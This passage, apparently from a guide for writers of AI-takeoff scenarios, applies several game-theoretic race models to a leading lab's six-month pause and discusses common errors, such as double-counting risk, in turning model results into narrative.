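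### A leader that slows for six months

Suppose Lab A is three months ahead of Labs B and C, which are level with each other. At full speed, the takeoff period would last 18 months. A finds worrying signs in its newest model, announces that it will stop capability research for six months, and keeps its safety researchers working. What do B and C do?

The one-shot game with fixed budgets, from the discussion of market structure, doesn't represent time, so the writer has to treat the pause as a lower average speed. Stopping for a third of the race cuts A's speed spending from 50 to about 33 percent of its budget. If B and C know this in advance and believe it, their best reply is to cut their own speed spending from 50 to 47 percent, and the risk of doom falls from 25 to 22 percent.

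The precipice model gives a much worse answer. If A is 0.3 points ahead, enmity is 0.5 and every lab knows the others' capabilities, A sets its safety at 0.6 before the pause and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If A then commits to total safety, B or C can win with any safety level below 0.7. Because B and C are equally capable, each undercuts the other until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. If B and C had merged, as the trailing companies do in the 2026 scenario, the merged lab would have no one to undercut and would win with a safety level of just under 0.7. The risk would then be about 30 percent, lower than before A paused. Luck would make these results less extreme. They also assume that the race ends while A is still holding back, which is a better fit for a pause in the last months of takeoff than for one at the beginning.

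Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model is dynamic and has two firms, so B and C have to share the role of follower. While A waits, the follower races and catches up in month three. In month four, the follower either stops too or overtakes A.

Without the model, a writer might not notice that A's announcement offers B and C nothing in return for stopping, because A will start again in month six whatever they do. B and C therefore face the same choice as a firm that slows down alone, which in the earlier worked example is worthwhile only if the danger is above 15 percent a year. If A had promised to wait for as long as the others also held back after catching up, a danger above 5 percent could have been enough. Secrecy also weakens the pause. If B can hide its best model for four months and passes A in month three, A won't find out until month seven, after the pause has ended.

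In an evolutionary model, B and C copy what seems to be working instead of calculating their best move. In Han and colleagues' formula, with three players in one race and unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work, safe conduct spreads only if a careless developer faces more than an 88 percent chance of disaster. During the pause, A's products fall behind and customers leave, so A is the lab most likely to change its habits and may end its pause early. But volunteers who played the AI race for money tended to do what their rival had just done. If B and C do the same, they slow down in the months after A does and speed up again when A does.

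**A calibrated model.** In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff. Finishing in 24 months instead of 18 corresponds to a share of about 19 percent. If A does this, Gan's equations and reported results imply that B and C lower their shares from 50 to about 48 percent, and that the industry's risk falls from 75 to roughly 71 percent. If all three labs took the extra six months, the risk would fall to about 61 percent. The labs in Gan's model start level, and giving A its three-month lead makes B and C respond even less.

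| Model | What B and C do | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, fixed budgets | Cut speed slightly and at once | Their compute plans change when A makes its announcement, and not again |
| One-shot, precipice | Drop precautions to beat each other | Both shorten their testing, and each names the other as the reason |
| Dynamic | Catch up, then stop or go past | What they do once they are level with A, in month four |
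| Evolutionary | Copy whoever has done well lately | Changes follow a rival's sales or accidents, not its announcements |
| Calibrated | Hardly change | Research shares stay within a few points of where they were |

Public estimates of how much compute a lab puts into research differ by far more than two or three points, so nobody outside the labs could tell the calibrated branch from the one with fixed budgets. The month-four test is much easier to check, because going past A means training a stronger model than A's, which usually shows up in a release or an outside evaluation. A story with room for only one scene about the rivals should probably use the month-four test.

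The writer should leave the percentages out of the finished branch. They come from different invented examples, so the difference between 22 and 71 percent doesn't show which model is more favorable to the pause. The branch can still use the findings that rivals slow only a little in the budget and calibrated models, that two level followers can be more dangerous than one, and that a pause with a fixed end date gives them little reason to join.

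### Errors of transfer

The easiest mistake is to pick one equilibrium and present it as the result. If the danger is between the pacing model's two cutoffs and the writer has the labs pace, the writer has made an assumption about trust and should say so, ideally by showing where the trust came from. The AI Futures Project does this well in a note to its pacing proposals, which describes both outcomes and what would move the companies from one to the other. It suggests that if every company trusted the same risk assessments, they would be in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could gradually step back from racing, but a single defector could send them all back to it.

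Treating a state as one mind is harder to avoid, since most of the models do it. In AI 2027, China has hawks who want action against Taiwan and doves who would rather steal another model. America has a committee on which a chief executive pretends to be neutral, then proposes a compromise that lets his company proceed at almost full speed. A writer can keep the state as a single player while solving the game, then ask whose change of mind would make the state act differently. In a 6–4 vote, for example, one member of the majority switching sides would produce a tie.

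The third error is to count the same risk twice. Suppose a writer takes the 75 percent chance of takeover from a forecast of a full-speed takeoff and combines it with the 25 percent risk of doom from a three-firm race model, as if the two were independent, to get 81 percent. The forecast's takeoff goes at full speed because companies are racing, so the extra six points count the race twice. Speed can be double-counted too. The AI Futures Project's forecasts already assume full speed, so a writer who shortens the takeoff because "the labs are racing" has sped it up twice. It is safer to take the level of risk from one model and use the other only to estimate how that level would change if somebody slowed down.

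### Where the story has to do the work

Some of the most important events in these scenarios, such as an employee leaking a memo or a hospital's software killing four people, have no counterpart in a race model. In most race models an accident either ends the game or doesn't happen, so they leave out smaller accidents that could frighten a board of directors.

Agreements also end for political reasons unrelated to the race. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. In the models, a player leaves a pact when it gains by cheating or when monitoring costs too much. The treaties Alexander cites suggest that a scenario should also allow for an election, or a war in a third country, to end a pact that both sides would have been better off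 keeping.

Personalities matter most when the numbers are close. In the 2026 scenario, Elaris keeps its models' reasoning readable because it values its reputation for reliability, even though this slows it down significantly. A race model can show how much ground that choice loses, but not which company would make it. To judge that, a writer needs to know something about the people who run the companies. The AI 2027 team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Such exercises are good for finding moves that no modeler thought to include, such as handing one company's computers to another, but they are a poor source of probabilities because the players know it's a game and the organisers choose the situation.
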